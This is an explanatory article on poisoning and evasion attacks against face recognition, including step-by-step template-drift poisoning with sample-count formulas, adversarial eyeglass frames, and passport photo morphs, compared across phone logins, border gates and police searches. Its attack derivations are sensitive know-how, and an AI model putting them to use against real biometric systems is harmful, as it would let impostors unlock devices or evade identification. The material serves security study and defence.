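# Poisoning attacks on face recognition and face templates, and why face authentication differs from identification

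## How a face recognition system decides, and what poisoning means

A face recognition system compares a picture of a face with stored data about known people and decides whether they match. It may check one person, as when a phone checks whether the person holding it is its owner, or search many, as when police try to identify a face from a video still. A poisoning attack targets what the system learns from. The attacker changes stored data, training data or model parameters, and the system makes wrong decisions later, sometimes long after the attacker has left. Whether a system is vulnerable depends on which of its parts learn and who can access them.

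### From camera to decision

Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) describe the usual steps in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey paper in computer security). First, a neural network called the detector finds the face. In their set-up, it takes a 640 by 640 pixel image and returns four numbers for a box around the face and ten for the coordinates of five landmarks on it. An alignment step then uses the landmarks to fit the face to a standard position, so that a tilted head and an upright one look much alike in the later stages. A second network, the antispoofer, checks whether the camera is facing a live person or a print or screen. This is called liveness detection, and a face that fails it is not processed further. The last network, the feature extractor, turns the aligned face, now 112 by 112 pixels, into an embedding, which is a list of 512 numbers.

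Recognition depends mostly on that list. Engineers train the extractor on photos of thousands of people until its lists are close together for photos of the same person and far apart for photos of different people. These people don't need to be future users. The extractor learns a general way to measure faces, so a vendor can ship the same copy to every customer and doesn't need to change it when a new user signs up.

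When a user signs up, or enrols, the system runs their first samples through the chain and stores the resulting embeddings as their template. At the next login it computes a fresh embedding, measures its distance from the template and accepts the login if the distance is no greater than a set threshold. A template often holds several embeddings, so the designer has to define how to measure distance from it. In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) tried the distance to the average of the stored embeddings and the distance to the nearest one. Other designs instead train a small classifier for each user. In *Exploring poisoning attacks against a face recognition system*, Garofalo (2018) used a support vector machine, which fits a boundary through the space of embeddings and accepts those on the user's side.

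The process described so far is authentication, or one-to-one verification, in which the system compares one face with the template for one claimed identity. In identification, the system compares the new embedding with many templates, called the gallery, to find out who the person is, if they are enrolled. The output is a list of candidates. According to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 37* (2022), the international standard for biometric terms, a system may return a fixed number of the most similar people or only those whose score passes a threshold. A system that always returns ten candidates does so even when the person is not in the gallery.

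ISO/IEC advises against using "authentication" as a synonym for verification or identification and prefers "recognition", which covers both. Security researchers mostly still use "authentication" for the one-to-one check. Some papers call one user's stored samples a "gallery", although it covers only one person.

### Distances, thresholds and errors

Suppose, to simplify the arithmetic, that a template has only three numbers. A user's template is (0.6, 0.8, 0.0), and a new image of the user gives (0.8, 0.6, 0.0). The differences are 0.2, −0.2 and 0. Their squares add up to 0.08, and the distance is the square root of that, about 0.28. If a stranger's image gives (0.0, 0.6, 0.8), the differences are −0.6, −0.2 and 0.8, the squares add up to 1.04, and the distance is about 1.02. With an acceptance threshold of 0.80, the system accepts the user and rejects the stranger.

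The same face never lands in exactly the same place twice, though. Say that ten attempts by the user give distances of 0.28, 0.35, 0.41, 0.47, 0.52, 0.58, 0.66, 0.74, 0.85 and 0.97, while ten strangers give 0.69, 0.82, 0.91, 1.02, 1.08, 1.13, 1.19, 1.24, 1.30 and 1.37. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of the user's own attempts that the system refuses. The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of other people's attempts that it accepts. Both depend on where the threshold sits:

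| Acceptance threshold | User refused | FRR | Strangers admitted | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 0.80 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 0.83 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 1.00 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 3 of 10 | 30% |

No setting brings both rates to zero, because the user's worst attempts are further from the template than the most similar strangers are. At 0.83 both rates are 20%, and this shared value is called the equal error rate (EER). Researchers like it because it sums up a system in one number.

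Real systems make far fewer errors than this toy example. Lovisotto and colleagues measured an EER of 0.9% for FaceNet, a widely studied extractor, at a threshold of 0.959, and 2.2% for an older network, VGG16, at 0.590. The two thresholds can't be compared directly because each network measures the distance between faces on its own scale. An EER of 0.9% still admits about one stranger in 110. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security*, the guidance for phone makers, gives a FAR of 1 in 50,000 and allows an FRR of 10% in exchange. A laboratory test with its threshold at the EER therefore accepts far more strangers than a phone should, and its results do not apply to phones without further testing.

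Another limit of FAR, according to Android, is that it describes randomly chosen strangers and gives too little information about targeted attacks. Suppose 1,000 outsiders each try once, and the system admits only one, a colleague of the user whom it accepts every time. The FAR is only 0.1%, but the colleague's impostor acceptance rate (IAR) is 100%. Lovisotto and colleagues use IAR to mean the share of one particular attacker's undisguised samples that the system accepts as the victim. Android uses the same initials for how often a system accepts a deliberate imitation, such as someone mimicking the user's voice.

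### Why templates change

Enrolment takes a few seconds, but a user's appearance keeps changing afterwards. Orrù, Marcialis and Roli (2019), in *A novel classification-selection approach for the self updating of template-based face recognition*, list ageing, expression, lighting and pose among the variations that a single capture session cannot cover. Beards and glasses also come and go. Asking people back for repeated sessions is expensive, but the designer can cover some of this variation at enrolment, for instance by having the user turn their head. To handle the rest, many systems update the template during normal use by adding new samples to it or replacing old ones.

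The risk is that the new sample belongs to somebody else. Some systems require further proof of identity before updating. According to Lovisotto and colleagues, Microsoft's Windows Hello at the time required the PIN or password again before an update. Apple's Face ID updated without further proof after a successful unlock if the picture was good enough. It also updated when the user typed the right passcode promptly after a failed attempt.

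Most designs also have an update threshold, which sets how closely a sample must match before it may change the template, and which can be stricter than the acceptance threshold. If the toy system accepts distances up to 0.80 but updates only at distances up to 0.50, the stranger at 0.69 still gets in but does not change the template. With both thresholds at 0.80, that stranger's face would join the template. The stricter update threshold also excludes the user's own samples at 0.52, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.74, which may well show the new beard and the bad lighting that the update was meant to capture. Lovisotto and colleagues write that current systems generally use one threshold for both purposes, to keep up with changes in the user.

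In *Are Adaptive Face Recognition Systems still Necessary?* (2020), Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues found that the benefit of updating a template depended on which samples the system kept. They collected photo-a-day projects from YouTube, covering 46 people over periods of up to twelve years. Each template began with the person's first five images. The rest arrived in time order, in batches, and the researchers tested each updated template on the next batch. They set the update threshold at a FAR of 1%. With a version of FaceNet that produces 128 numbers, a template that never changed had an average EER of 2.54%. Adding every sample that passed the threshold gave 2.70%, possibly a slight loss, though the difference is smaller than the variation between batches. Keeping only the five samples closest to the person's average lowered the EER to 0.62%.

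Orrù and colleagues think that impostors explain why plain updating performed poorly. A few strangers pass the threshold by chance, and their faces are added to the template and never removed. The share of impostor samples rose with successive batches in every model they tried, even with no attacker. This seems to me the paper's most useful finding for anyone worried about poisoning, because it means that templates can go bad on their own.

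The 0.62% is weaker evidence that updating corrects for ageing than it appears, because the unchanged template did not get worse with time. Its EER was 3.51% on the first batch and averaged 2.54% on the later ones. Much of the gain may come from better-chosen samples, regardless of their date.

### What each attack changes, and when

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by whether they happen during training, when a model learns its parameters, or during deployment, when it applies them to new inputs.

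In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a deployed system so that the network computes a misleading result. In a presentation attack, which also happens at the moment of decision, the attacker shows the camera an artefact such as a printed photo, a video on a screen or a 3D-printed mask. Liveness detection is meant to catch these artefacts. The two attacks overlap, since a physical object can carry an alteration designed to mislead the network. Neither attack changes the system itself, so the attacker has to present the altered input or artefact again each time.

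A poisoning attack changes the system, either by inserting or modifying some of the samples that a model learns from (data poisoning) or by changing the model's parameters (model poisoning). The effect lasts until somebody finds it and repairs or replaces the damaged part. Attackers commonly use poisoning to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that occurs only when a chosen face or pattern, the trigger, is present. Without the trigger the system works normally, so an ordinary accuracy test can miss the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input.

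Template update blurs this division into stages, because the system both judges and learns from every login that passes the update threshold. Someone with no access to the vendor's servers or training data can therefore carry out a training-stage attack by standing in front of the camera, which is why a face login that updates itself deserves separate study.

In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) also classify attacks by the damage they do. An integrity violation lets the attacker's activity through while normal operation continues, as when a stranger can unlock a phone and the owner notices nothing. An availability violation stops the system from serving its legitimate users, as when the owner can no longer log in. A third category, privacy violations, covers attacks that extract information. Attacks are targeted if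 they aim at particular samples and indiscriminate if any sample will do. These terms come from work on classifiers that serve everybody, and they fit a single template a little awkwardly. Ruining one person's template is an availability violation, but it locks out only that person.

Researchers also specify what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, and a black-box attacker does not. White-box results show the worst case and are useful for testing defences, but they are weak evidence of how often a real attacker would succeed. According to Cinà and colleagues, the attacker in most black-box poisoning studies prepares the attack on a substitute model and hopes it also works on the target model.

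An attacker can poison four things in a face recognition system:

- **One user's template.** Phones keep it in protected storage, so an outsider cannot simply edit it, but the update procedure writes to it in the normal course of use.
- **One user's classifier**, where the system has one. New samples reach it through retraining, which moves the boundary between acceptance and refusal.
- **The shared network.** The way in is through training photos gathered from outside sources, a pretrained model from an untrusted supplier, or a contractor who does the training. One corrupted network can affect every user of every system that contains it.
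- **A gallery.** Whoever supplies the photos can alter them before the operator collects them, and the people who appear in those photos may have reasons of their own to do so.

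## How the risks of authentication and identification differ

A phone login and a police search can run on the same shared network and still attract different attackers. At the login, the attacker wants a match. In the search, the person in the video still usually wants none. The two modes also differ in who supplies the stored pictures, how often an attacker can try and how many people one bad picture affects. Products vary, but the usual arrangements are as follows:

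| | Authentication (one-to-one) | Identification (one-to-many) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | Accept if the face is close enough to the template of the claimed identity | Return the closest people in the gallery, either a fixed number or all who pass a threshold |
| Who supplies enrolment data | The user, in front of the phone or through a passport application | Police or a border agency, or whoever posted the photos that an operator copies from the web |
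| What changes after deployment | The user's template, if the system updates it | The gallery, as the operator adds and removes people; sometimes the threshold |
| Attempts allowed | Usually a few, before the system asks for a PIN or an officer steps in | No fixed limit; the operator can search again with another photo or a lower threshold |
| Attacker's usual aim | Being accepted as one particular user | Not being found |
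| Who notices an error | The user notices a refusal at once; perhaps nobody notices a stranger getting in | A reviewer may catch a wrong candidate, or the police stop the wrong person; nobody sees a missed match |
| People one poisoned item affects | One template affects one user | One gallery photo affects the person it shows and anyone whose search returns it |

A template takes part only in checks on its owner, whereas a gallery photo takes part in every search.

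The risk of poisoning depends heavily on who supplies the enrolment data, because an attacker who provides the stored picture doesn't have to break into anything. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk on the face evaluations of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how this can happen with passports. Some countries let applicants send in their own photo, so an applicant can submit a morph, a single image blended from two faces. The second person can then travel on the first person's passport, because the border gate correctly compares one live face with one stored face, but the stored face resembles both people.

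The University of Maryland's *What are poisoning attacks?* describes an attack in which a company asks its employees for photos for its door system and one of them sends a picture prepared in advance. A phone instead takes the enrolment samples with its own camera, so an outsider has a better chance of poisoning the template later, when the system updates it.

### How false matches add up in a search

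Suppose that an operator searches for someone who is not in the gallery and treats every score that passes the threshold as a match. A comparison with one stranger produces a false match with a probability equal to the FAR, and produces none with probability 1 − FAR. If the N comparisons are independent, the chance that all of them come out right is (1 − FAR)^N. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

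1 − (1 − FAR)^N

With a FAR of one in a million, this gives:

| People in the gallery (N) | Chance of at least one false match | Average number of false matches per search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.000001 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 12,000,000 | over 99.99% | 12 |

One in a million is also the figure Apple claims for Face ID, according to Grother, although Apple adds that the risk is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. A threshold that is very safe on a phone would thus give a police force with a million photos a wrong name in most searches for people who aren't in those photos. The FAR of 1 in 50,000 in Android's guidance for phones would give a false match in 18% of such searches, even with a gallery of only 10,000 photos.

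The independence assumption fails in real searches because every comparison uses the same new image. Some faces and some bad photos resemble many strangers, while others resemble hardly any. If half of the people searched for had a FAR of zero and the other half a FAR of two in a million, the average would still be one in a million, and a search of a million photos would still yield one false match on average. But the share of searches with at least one false match would drop from 63% to 43%, because all the false matches would fall on half of the people, for whom the chance would be 86%. When people differ in this way, the formula overstates the average risk and understates the risk for people with the higher FAR.

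Grother's figures suggest that the chance of a false match varies a great deal between groups of people. At a threshold with a nominal FAR of 3 in 100,000, one algorithm compared men aged 20 to 35 with other men from the same part of the world. The actual rate ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 1,550, depending on the region. By the formula, a search of a gallery of 10,000 men from one such region would have a 34% chance of a false match at the lower rate and a 99.8% chance at the higher rate. Grother also gives an example for searches themselves. At a threshold meant to give a false match in 1 in 500 searches, one algorithm gave a false match in 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women.

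Twins and siblings are also a problem, accounting for some of the high scores between supposedly different people in a gallery of 12 million mugshots. Other high scores come from clerical errors that file one person under two names.

Operators run identification searches in two ways. In what Grother calls a "lights out" search, the system applies a threshold and nobody reviews the result, so the threshold has to be very strict. In an investigation, the system returns a fixed number of candidates, such as eight, and a person compares them with the search image. If the right person is not in the gallery, only the reviewer can prevent a mistaken arrest. Grother cites Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, whom police wrongly arrested after face searches. The distinction between the two kinds of search is not always fixed. In an example modelled on the product of Clearview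 AI, a face search company, a search at a threshold of 45 returns nobody, so the operator lowers it to 42 and gets two leads.

A large gallery helps someone who is trying to avoid identification. If the system lists the eight highest-scoring candidates, the evader stays off the list when eight other people score higher than the evader's own record, and a gallery of 12 million people contains more lookalikes than one of 10,000. If the system uses a threshold, a large gallery helps indirectly, because the operator has to set a stricter threshold to limit false matches, and the evader's own record is then less likely to meet it.

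### What NIST's accuracy tests show

NIST tests algorithms that developers submit, using photos the developers never see. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* explains that the programme, formerly called the Face Recognition Vendor Test, is now split into one track for recognition (FRTE) and one for other image analysis (FATE). The one-to-one results use a false match rate and a false non-match rate, which correspond to the FAR and FRR for a single comparison of two photos.

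More than 350 algorithms have entered NIST's one-to-one test, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, published in March 2026. The most accurate include those from QazSmartVision, Paravision, Cloudwalk and Innovatrics, but a mid-ranked entrant such as Iris ID is a better guide to ordinary products. Iris ID came 112th in a comparison of border photos, wrongly rejecting 1.08% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in a million. Android's guidance allows phones a false acceptance rate twenty times as high and a false rejection rate about nine times as high. However, the border figures come from single comparisons of stored photos, while a phone also has to cope with poor light and tilted heads.

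The vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it ranked first in the one-to-many test for every kind of mugshot search, including the one with 12 million identities, and for matching visa photos to border photos. It reports that its errors on the visa and border test have fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. These are the vendor's own claims about a public test. They are a reasonable source for a ranking but give little information about how often the algorithm fails.

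In early 2023, an IDEMIA algorithm achieved 99.88% accuracy in the 12-million mugshot test, as Biometric Update reported in *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, another vendor's page, gives the best miss rate as 0.12% when 0.3% of searches for people not in the gallery produce a false match. By the formula, keeping false matches to that level among 12 million people requires a FAR of about one in 4 billion. Progress in the best case had already slowed by 2023, since NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) put the best algorithms' search errors below 0.2% for good portraits in a gallery of that size. NIST considered human review necessary for poor or old photos.

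Old photos are still hard to match. Grother reports that a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm, searching a gallery of 1.6 million people, missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men who had enrolled in their early teens and were photographed again ten years later. A phone can update its template as its user's face changes, but the operator of a search system usually has to obtain a newer photo first.

Grother says a face search will succeed 100% of the time if the algorithm is recent and among the leaders, the person is in the database, the stored photo isn't too old, the image has few quality problems and nobody has manipulated it. An attacker aims to break the last condition, so a high rank in these tests is no evidence of resistance to evasion or poisoning. NIST tests the detection of morphs and presentation attacks separately.

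### The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability

Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial biometric recognition*, a review of attacks on biometric systems, describe an attacker under three headings. The goal is the damage the attacker wants to do, and whether it concerns one person or anyone at all. Knowledge covers what the attacker has learned about the system, such as its features, its matching rule, its training data or its stored templates. Capability is what the attacker can change: the image at the moment of decision, the data the system learns from, or both, and how much of it. Applied to three common systems, the model looks like this:

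| | Phone login | Border gate | Police search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Unlock the phone as its owner, perhaps repeatedly | Pass as the passport holder, or as any expected traveller; on a watchlist, avoid a match | Keep one's own record off the candidate list |
| Knowledge | Photos of the owner and the general design, but rarely the stored template | The passport photo and the procedure, but little about the network | Perhaps which photo the police hold, but rarely the network or the threshold |
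| Capability | Show a face a few times; with repeated access, influence template updates | Submit a passport photo, where the country allows it; show a face while staff may be watching | Change one's appearance; sometimes alter web photos before an operator collects them |

A border gate is hard to classify because it may work in either mode. A gate that reads a passport and compares its photo with the traveller's face performs authentication. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7* (Grother, Hom et al., 2021) evaluated identification for paperless travel, where the traveller shows no document and the system looks for the face among stored ones. If the gallery holds the 300 passengers of one flight, an impostor can resemble any of them rather than one particular person. At a FAR of one in a million, an undisguised stranger has a 0.03% chance of being accepted, which is small but 300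 times the chance at a passport gate with the same threshold.

If the same gate also searches a watchlist, it must handle travellers who want to avoid a match there. Grother describes a spoofer as trying to maximise similarity to somebody else, and an evader as trying to minimise similarity to their own earlier enrolment. A stricter threshold makes spoofing harder but evasion easier. The operator can reduce this conflict by setting separate thresholds for the passenger list and the watchlist, but each threshold still involves the same trade-off.

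The knowledge row also shows why faces are harder to protect than most credentials. Grother rates face photos as easy to obtain, from social media, weddings, conferences and company websites, and usable fingerprint and iris images as difficult. An attacker who knows which network the login uses can compute an embedding from just a photo of the owner, without access to the phone. That embedding will be close to those in the stored template, though how close depends on the photo.

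*FACESEC*, a framework for testing the robustness of face recognition, includes attacks in which the attacker knows either the network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) or its training data, but not both. On five systems, knowing the architecture helped the attacker significantly more than knowing the training data. A vendor that builds on a published architecture therefore helps an attacker more than one whose training photos leak.

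### Eyeglasses that change the answer

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) tested whether a person could mislead a face recognition network by wearing glasses with a printed pattern on the frames. They tested only evasion, so their attacker acts after training has ended and cannot alter the training data or labels.

The attacked networks were classifiers that assign each person on a fixed list a probability for each image, with the probabilities adding up to one. The first network, which other researchers had built, covered 2,622 celebrities. Sharif and colleagues trained two more to include people who could come to the laboratory. One covered ten people, including five celebrities, and the other covered 143, including 140 celebrities. Both reused the first 37 layers of the 2,622-celebrity network and learned only a new final stage, from about 40 images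 per person.

In a white-box attack, a computer can work out how each pixel affects the result. Write x for the photo, r for the change to the frames, f(x + r) for the network's list of probabilities and t for the target. To impersonate the target, the researchers looked for the r that minimises

loss(f(x + r), t)

where the loss falls as the probability of t rises. For dodging, where any wrong name will do, they maximised the loss for the wearer's own name. In both cases the computer starts from plain frames and changes their colours in small steps, each in the direction that improves the result.

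A pattern that works on one digital photo may fail on a real face. When the researchers digitally altered the whole face, every attempt succeeded, with an average change of 1.7 per pixel. Printing and scanning changed pixels by 22.9 on average, which would obscure such a pattern. The researchers therefore confined the changes to eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of the image, and looked for one pattern that worked across many photos of the wearer. They also penalised abrupt colour changes and colours that a printer can't reproduce.

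On digital images, frames alone were enough to dodge recognition in every attempt. Impersonation succeeded every time against the two smaller networks and in 91.67% of attempts against the largest. The researchers suggest that it sometimes failed against the largest because, with 2,622 people on the list, other identities sometimes lie between the attacker and the target.

Three of the four researchers wore printed glasses in front of a camera. All three dodged the 143-person network in every image. Against the ten-person network, they succeeded in 100%, 97% and 80% of images. The man who succeeded in 80% had failed completely with normal frames and needed a pair that covered 10% of the image. He was the only one of the ten people who wore glasses in the training photos, and the researchers suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him.

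Impersonation was less reliable. The last column counts only images in which the target's probability exceeded a threshold, which was 0.85 for the ten-person network and 0.90 for the other:

| People on the list | Wearer and target | Target named | Target named, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Man, 41, as Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| 10 | Woman, 24, as a male colleague | 88% | 75% |
| 10 | Man, 24, as Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
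| 143 | Man, 41, as John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Woman, 24, as Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
| 143 | Man, 24, as Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Six pairings of three wearers are too few to estimate how often a random attacker would succeed, but the range of success rates, from 0% to 100%, suggests that the pairing of attacker and victim matters a great deal. The conditions also favoured the attacker, with a room without outside windows, a fixed distance from the camera and a neutral expression.

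Sharif and colleagues remark that a success rate of one in six may be enough against an access-control system that doesn't limit attempts. If attempts were independent, five of them at 16% would give a 58% chance of getting in at least once. A person hiding from cameras, however, must succeed every time. At 80% per image, the chance of dodging recognition in five independent images is only 33%, and at 97% it is about 87%. Successive frames from one camera are far from independent, so these figures indicate only that repetition helps an impersonator and hurts an evader, not by how much.

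In a smaller black-box experiment, the researchers attacked Face++, a commercial recognition service, after training it on the same ten people. They tried four pairings, using only digital images, and all four succeeded after an average of 25 to 134 queries, depending on the pairing. The service returned its three most probable names with confidence scores, which the attack program used to measure its progress. A phone that only accepts or rejects a face, and soon requires the PIN, gives an attacker far less information.

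The same four researchers returned to the glasses in *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018). They describe these attacks as more dangerous than earlier work had demonstrated and claim improvements in both dodging and impersonation. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), a later version of that study, treats the glasses as one case of a wider problem, in which an attacker must meet several other requirements while misleading the network.

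### What carries over to one-to-one matching

Sharif and colleagues mention unlocking someone else's laptop or phone as a reason to worry about impersonation. But the networks they tested choose from a fixed list of people, so an attacker only has to look more like the target than like anyone else on the list. To pass a login, the attacker has to come within a set distance of the victim's template, regardless of how they compare with other people.

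The toy system has an acceptance threshold of 0.80. If the glasses bring the attacker to a distance of 0.95 from the victim, and everyone else on the list is at least 1.05 away, a system that names the nearest person will name the victim, but a login will reject the attacker because 0.95 exceeds the threshold. Success rates measured without a threshold therefore give almost no information about how often the attack would work on a login.

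The success rates with a threshold are more relevant, but the thresholds were loose by the standards of a phone. At a threshold of 0.90, the 143-person network accepted 0.4% of undisguised impostors, 200 times the rate of 1 in 50,000 in Android's guidance. When the researchers tightened the threshold until no impostor got in, the network accepted only 41% of genuine images, which they judged unusable. The ten-person network had no false acceptances at 0.85, but a test on so few people can't establish a rate as low as 1 in 50,000. Two pairings, both on the 143-person network, still succeeded in every image with the threshold, but the experiment can't show whether they would succeed against a better network with a stricter threshold.

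Dodging recognition is the attacker's goal in a police search, but at a login it only leads to a refusal, which any stranger would get even without special glasses.

One-to-one systems share the underlying weakness, which is that a small, calculated change to an image can greatly change a network's features. The glasses worked through the 37 reused layers, which do much the same job as the feature extractor in a one-to-one system. Evidence from threshold matching supports this. *Biometrics* (2021), a review of biometric security, reports a test of ArcFace, a widely used extractor, at a FAR of 0.1%. ArcFace accepted 99.82% of genuine pairs of ordinary photos, but only 0.17% when a program called AdvFaces had altered the images. *AdvBiom* (2023) describes a similar generator whose altered faces misled five face recognition systems without being tailored to any of them.

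However, the ArcFace result measures dodging, because it concerns genuine pairs that stopped matching. A login attacker needs a false match with one particular person, and a collapse in genuine matches doesn't show how hard that is. The alterations were also digital, so they matter most where an attacker can feed images into the system in place of the camera's, a route that Grother lists separately from showing something to the camera. At a phone's own camera, the attacker would need a physical object that survives printing and changes of light and also passes the liveness check. The networks in the eyeglasses experiment had no liveness check.

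Defending the extractor also has a drawback. According to *Biometrics*, training a network on altered images so that it learns to resist them lowered its accuracy on ordinary photos from 99.13% to 98.27%, which roughly doubled its error rate from 0.87% to 1.73%.

In a login system that updates its template, evasion can also be the first step of a poisoning attack. If the system accepts a disguised attacker and the sample passes the update threshold, the system adds the attacker's image to the template.

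### What was new in 2018

Classifiers that pick a name from a list have received much attention, but researchers have also studied attacks on face authentication since at least 2012. That year, Biggio and colleagues published a poisoning attack on a face template in a system that verified one claimed identity. In *Fishy Faces*, Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues (2018) poisoned a face authentication system and argued that such systems urgently need evaluation and protection against these attacks.

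Garofalo claims less in the summary of his thesis, where he describes applying "an existing poisoning attack" to a system based on state-of-the-art face recognition. The new part was the target, which combined a deep neural network with a support vector machine for each user. This was a contribution because deep networks had replaced the older methods of describing a face by 2018, and an attack on the older methods could not show whether the new features would resist poisoning.

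Loose vocabulary helps perpetuate the confusion between authentication and identification. Garofalo's summary calls face recognition systems "identification tools" in one sentence and authenticators in the next. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, limits its biometric section to attacks on authentication but includes the eyeglasses attack by Sharif and colleagues, whose networks chose among listed people. The survey does correctly classify the eyeglasses as a decision-time attack, separate from training-stage poisoning. The word "authentication" in a title or survey heading doesn't establish that a result applies to a login, so readers have to check the decision rule used in the experiment.

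## Shifting a stored face template step by step

A face login that updates its template adds a new sample only if the sample is close enough to the template, and an attacker's own face is normally too far away. But each update moves the template a little, and the system compares the next sample with the moved template. An attacker can show a picture that only just passes, follow it with one slightly less like the victim, and continue until their own face passes without a picture. In *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012) calculated how many pictures this takes and simulated the attack on photos of 40 people. To their knowledge, they were the first to point out this weakness in adaptive biometric systems.

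In the toy login with three-number templates, suppose both thresholds are 0.80 and the template is the average of ten samples. The system refuses a stranger whose face is 1.02 from the template. But a picture that lies 0.80 from the template in the stranger's direction passes, and because it makes up a tenth of the new average, it moves the template by 0.08. A second picture, 0.80 from the new position in the same direction, can move it another 0.08. After three pictures the template has moved 0.24, so the stranger is 0.78 away and the system lets them in.

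### The template and its two update rules

The system that Biggio and colleagues studied stores a single template per user, which is the average of the feature lists from the user's n enrolment images, and it scores each new sample by its distance from that average:

score = 1 / (1 + distance)

An identical sample scores 1, a sample at a distance of 0.25 scores 0.8, and one at a distance of 1 scores 0.5. A higher score threshold is therefore stricter, while a higher distance threshold is looser. The update threshold is usually the higher of the two score thresholds.

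The attacker needs to know how far from the template a sample can be and still change it. Rearranging the score formula gives this distance, r:

r = 1 / (update threshold) − 1

With an update threshold of 0.8, r is 0.25. Each sample within that distance then moves the average part of the way towards itself:

new average = old average + (sample − old average) / n

The paper compares two rules for n. Under the infinite-window rule, n grows by one before each update. All the samples the system has added therefore have equal weight, and each new sample gets less weight when it is added than the previous one did. Under the finite-window rule, n stays at its initial value, so each new sample gets a weight of 1/n and the influence of older samples fades.

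### How many samples the attack takes

The calculation comes from computer security, where a program learns what normal network traffic looks like and flags anything too far from the average. Nelson and Joseph analysed the infinite window for such a program in 2006. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) presents the same model and concludes that the attacker's effort grows exponentially with the distance to cover, which is encouraging for defenders. *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) gives another proof and extends the analysis to finite windows, where the results are much less encouraging. Biggio and colleagues applied both results to faces, replacing normal traffic with the victim's template and the intrusion with the attacker's face.

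Let D be the distance from the victim's template to the attacker's average face. The best attack sample lies on the straight line between the two, at a distance r from the current template, where r is the update threshold. A sample further ahead would fail the threshold, and one off to the side would move the template less toward the attacker's face.

Under the finite window, each such sample moves the template by r/n, so i samples move it by i × r/n. Covering the whole distance D therefore takes

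nD/r samples.

Under the infinite window the steps get shorter. The first moves the template by r/(n + 1), the second by r/(n + 2), and so on, so that the total after i samples is

r × [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)]

This sum is always less than r × ln(1 + i/n), where ln is the natural logarithm. Setting that limit equal to D and solving for i shows that the attacker needs

at least n(exp(D/r) − 1) samples,

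where exp(x) is 2.718… raised to the power x.

Suppose that the attacker's average face is 2r from the victim's template and that both thresholds are equal. The attacker's average face first passes when the template has moved by r, and the replacement is complete when it has moved by 2r:

| | Finite window | Infinite window |
|---|---|---|
| First acceptance, n = 10 | 10 samples | 19 samples |
| Full replacement, n = 10 | 20 samples | 68 samples |
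| First acceptance, n = 5 | 5 samples | 10 samples |
| Full replacement, n = 5 | 10 samples | 36 samples |

The infinite-window figures come from adding up the steps one by one. The lower bound for full replacement is slightly smaller, at 64 for n = 10 and 32 for n = 5.

An attacker who only wants to get in can stop preparing pictures once the system first accepts their own face. If the thresholds for login and template update are equal, every later login with that face also updates the template. Under the finite window with n = 10, ten such logins would close 65% of the remaining distance.

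At first acceptance, the template is halfway between the two people, so the victim's average face is also at the edge of acceptance. Impersonation therefore tends to lock the victim out too. An attacker who wants only to lock the victim out can move the template in any direction, and the two people don't need to look alike. With equal thresholds and n = 10, ten samples under the finite window are enough to put the victim's average face at the edge of acceptance.

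The bounds printed in the 2012 paper contain an error. They divide D by the update threshold, but the derivation requires dividing by the radius r, which the paper defines correctly just before. *Secure Machine Learning against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Russu, 2017), a thesis from the same university, also limits each attack sample by a distance from the template. With an update threshold of 0.95, r is about 0.053. If the attacker is 0.1 away and n is 10, the printed finite-window formula gives about one sample and the corrected formula gives 19. The two formulas agree only at a threshold of about 0.62, and above that the printed one underestimates how many samples the attack needs. The error doesn't seem to affect the experiment, because the simulated attack used the correct distance.

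### Other ways of forgetting old samples

The finite window in these calculations makes room for each new sample by removing a share of the current average, rather than any particular sample. A designer could instead store the samples and drop one at each update. Kloft and Laskov examined whether the choice of sample to drop would stop the attack.

Dropping a random stored sample gives the same result on average, nD/r. Kloft and Laskov simulated dropping the stored sample most similar to the new one, which should make similar attack pictures replace one another and leave the genuine samples alone. With 100 stored samples and 500 attack samples, the template still moved at a steady rate. The attack was about as slow as under the infinite window when each sample had only a few numbers, and about as fast as under the ordinary finite window when each had 100. Face embeddings contain 128 or 512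 numbers, so this rule is unlikely to protect them.

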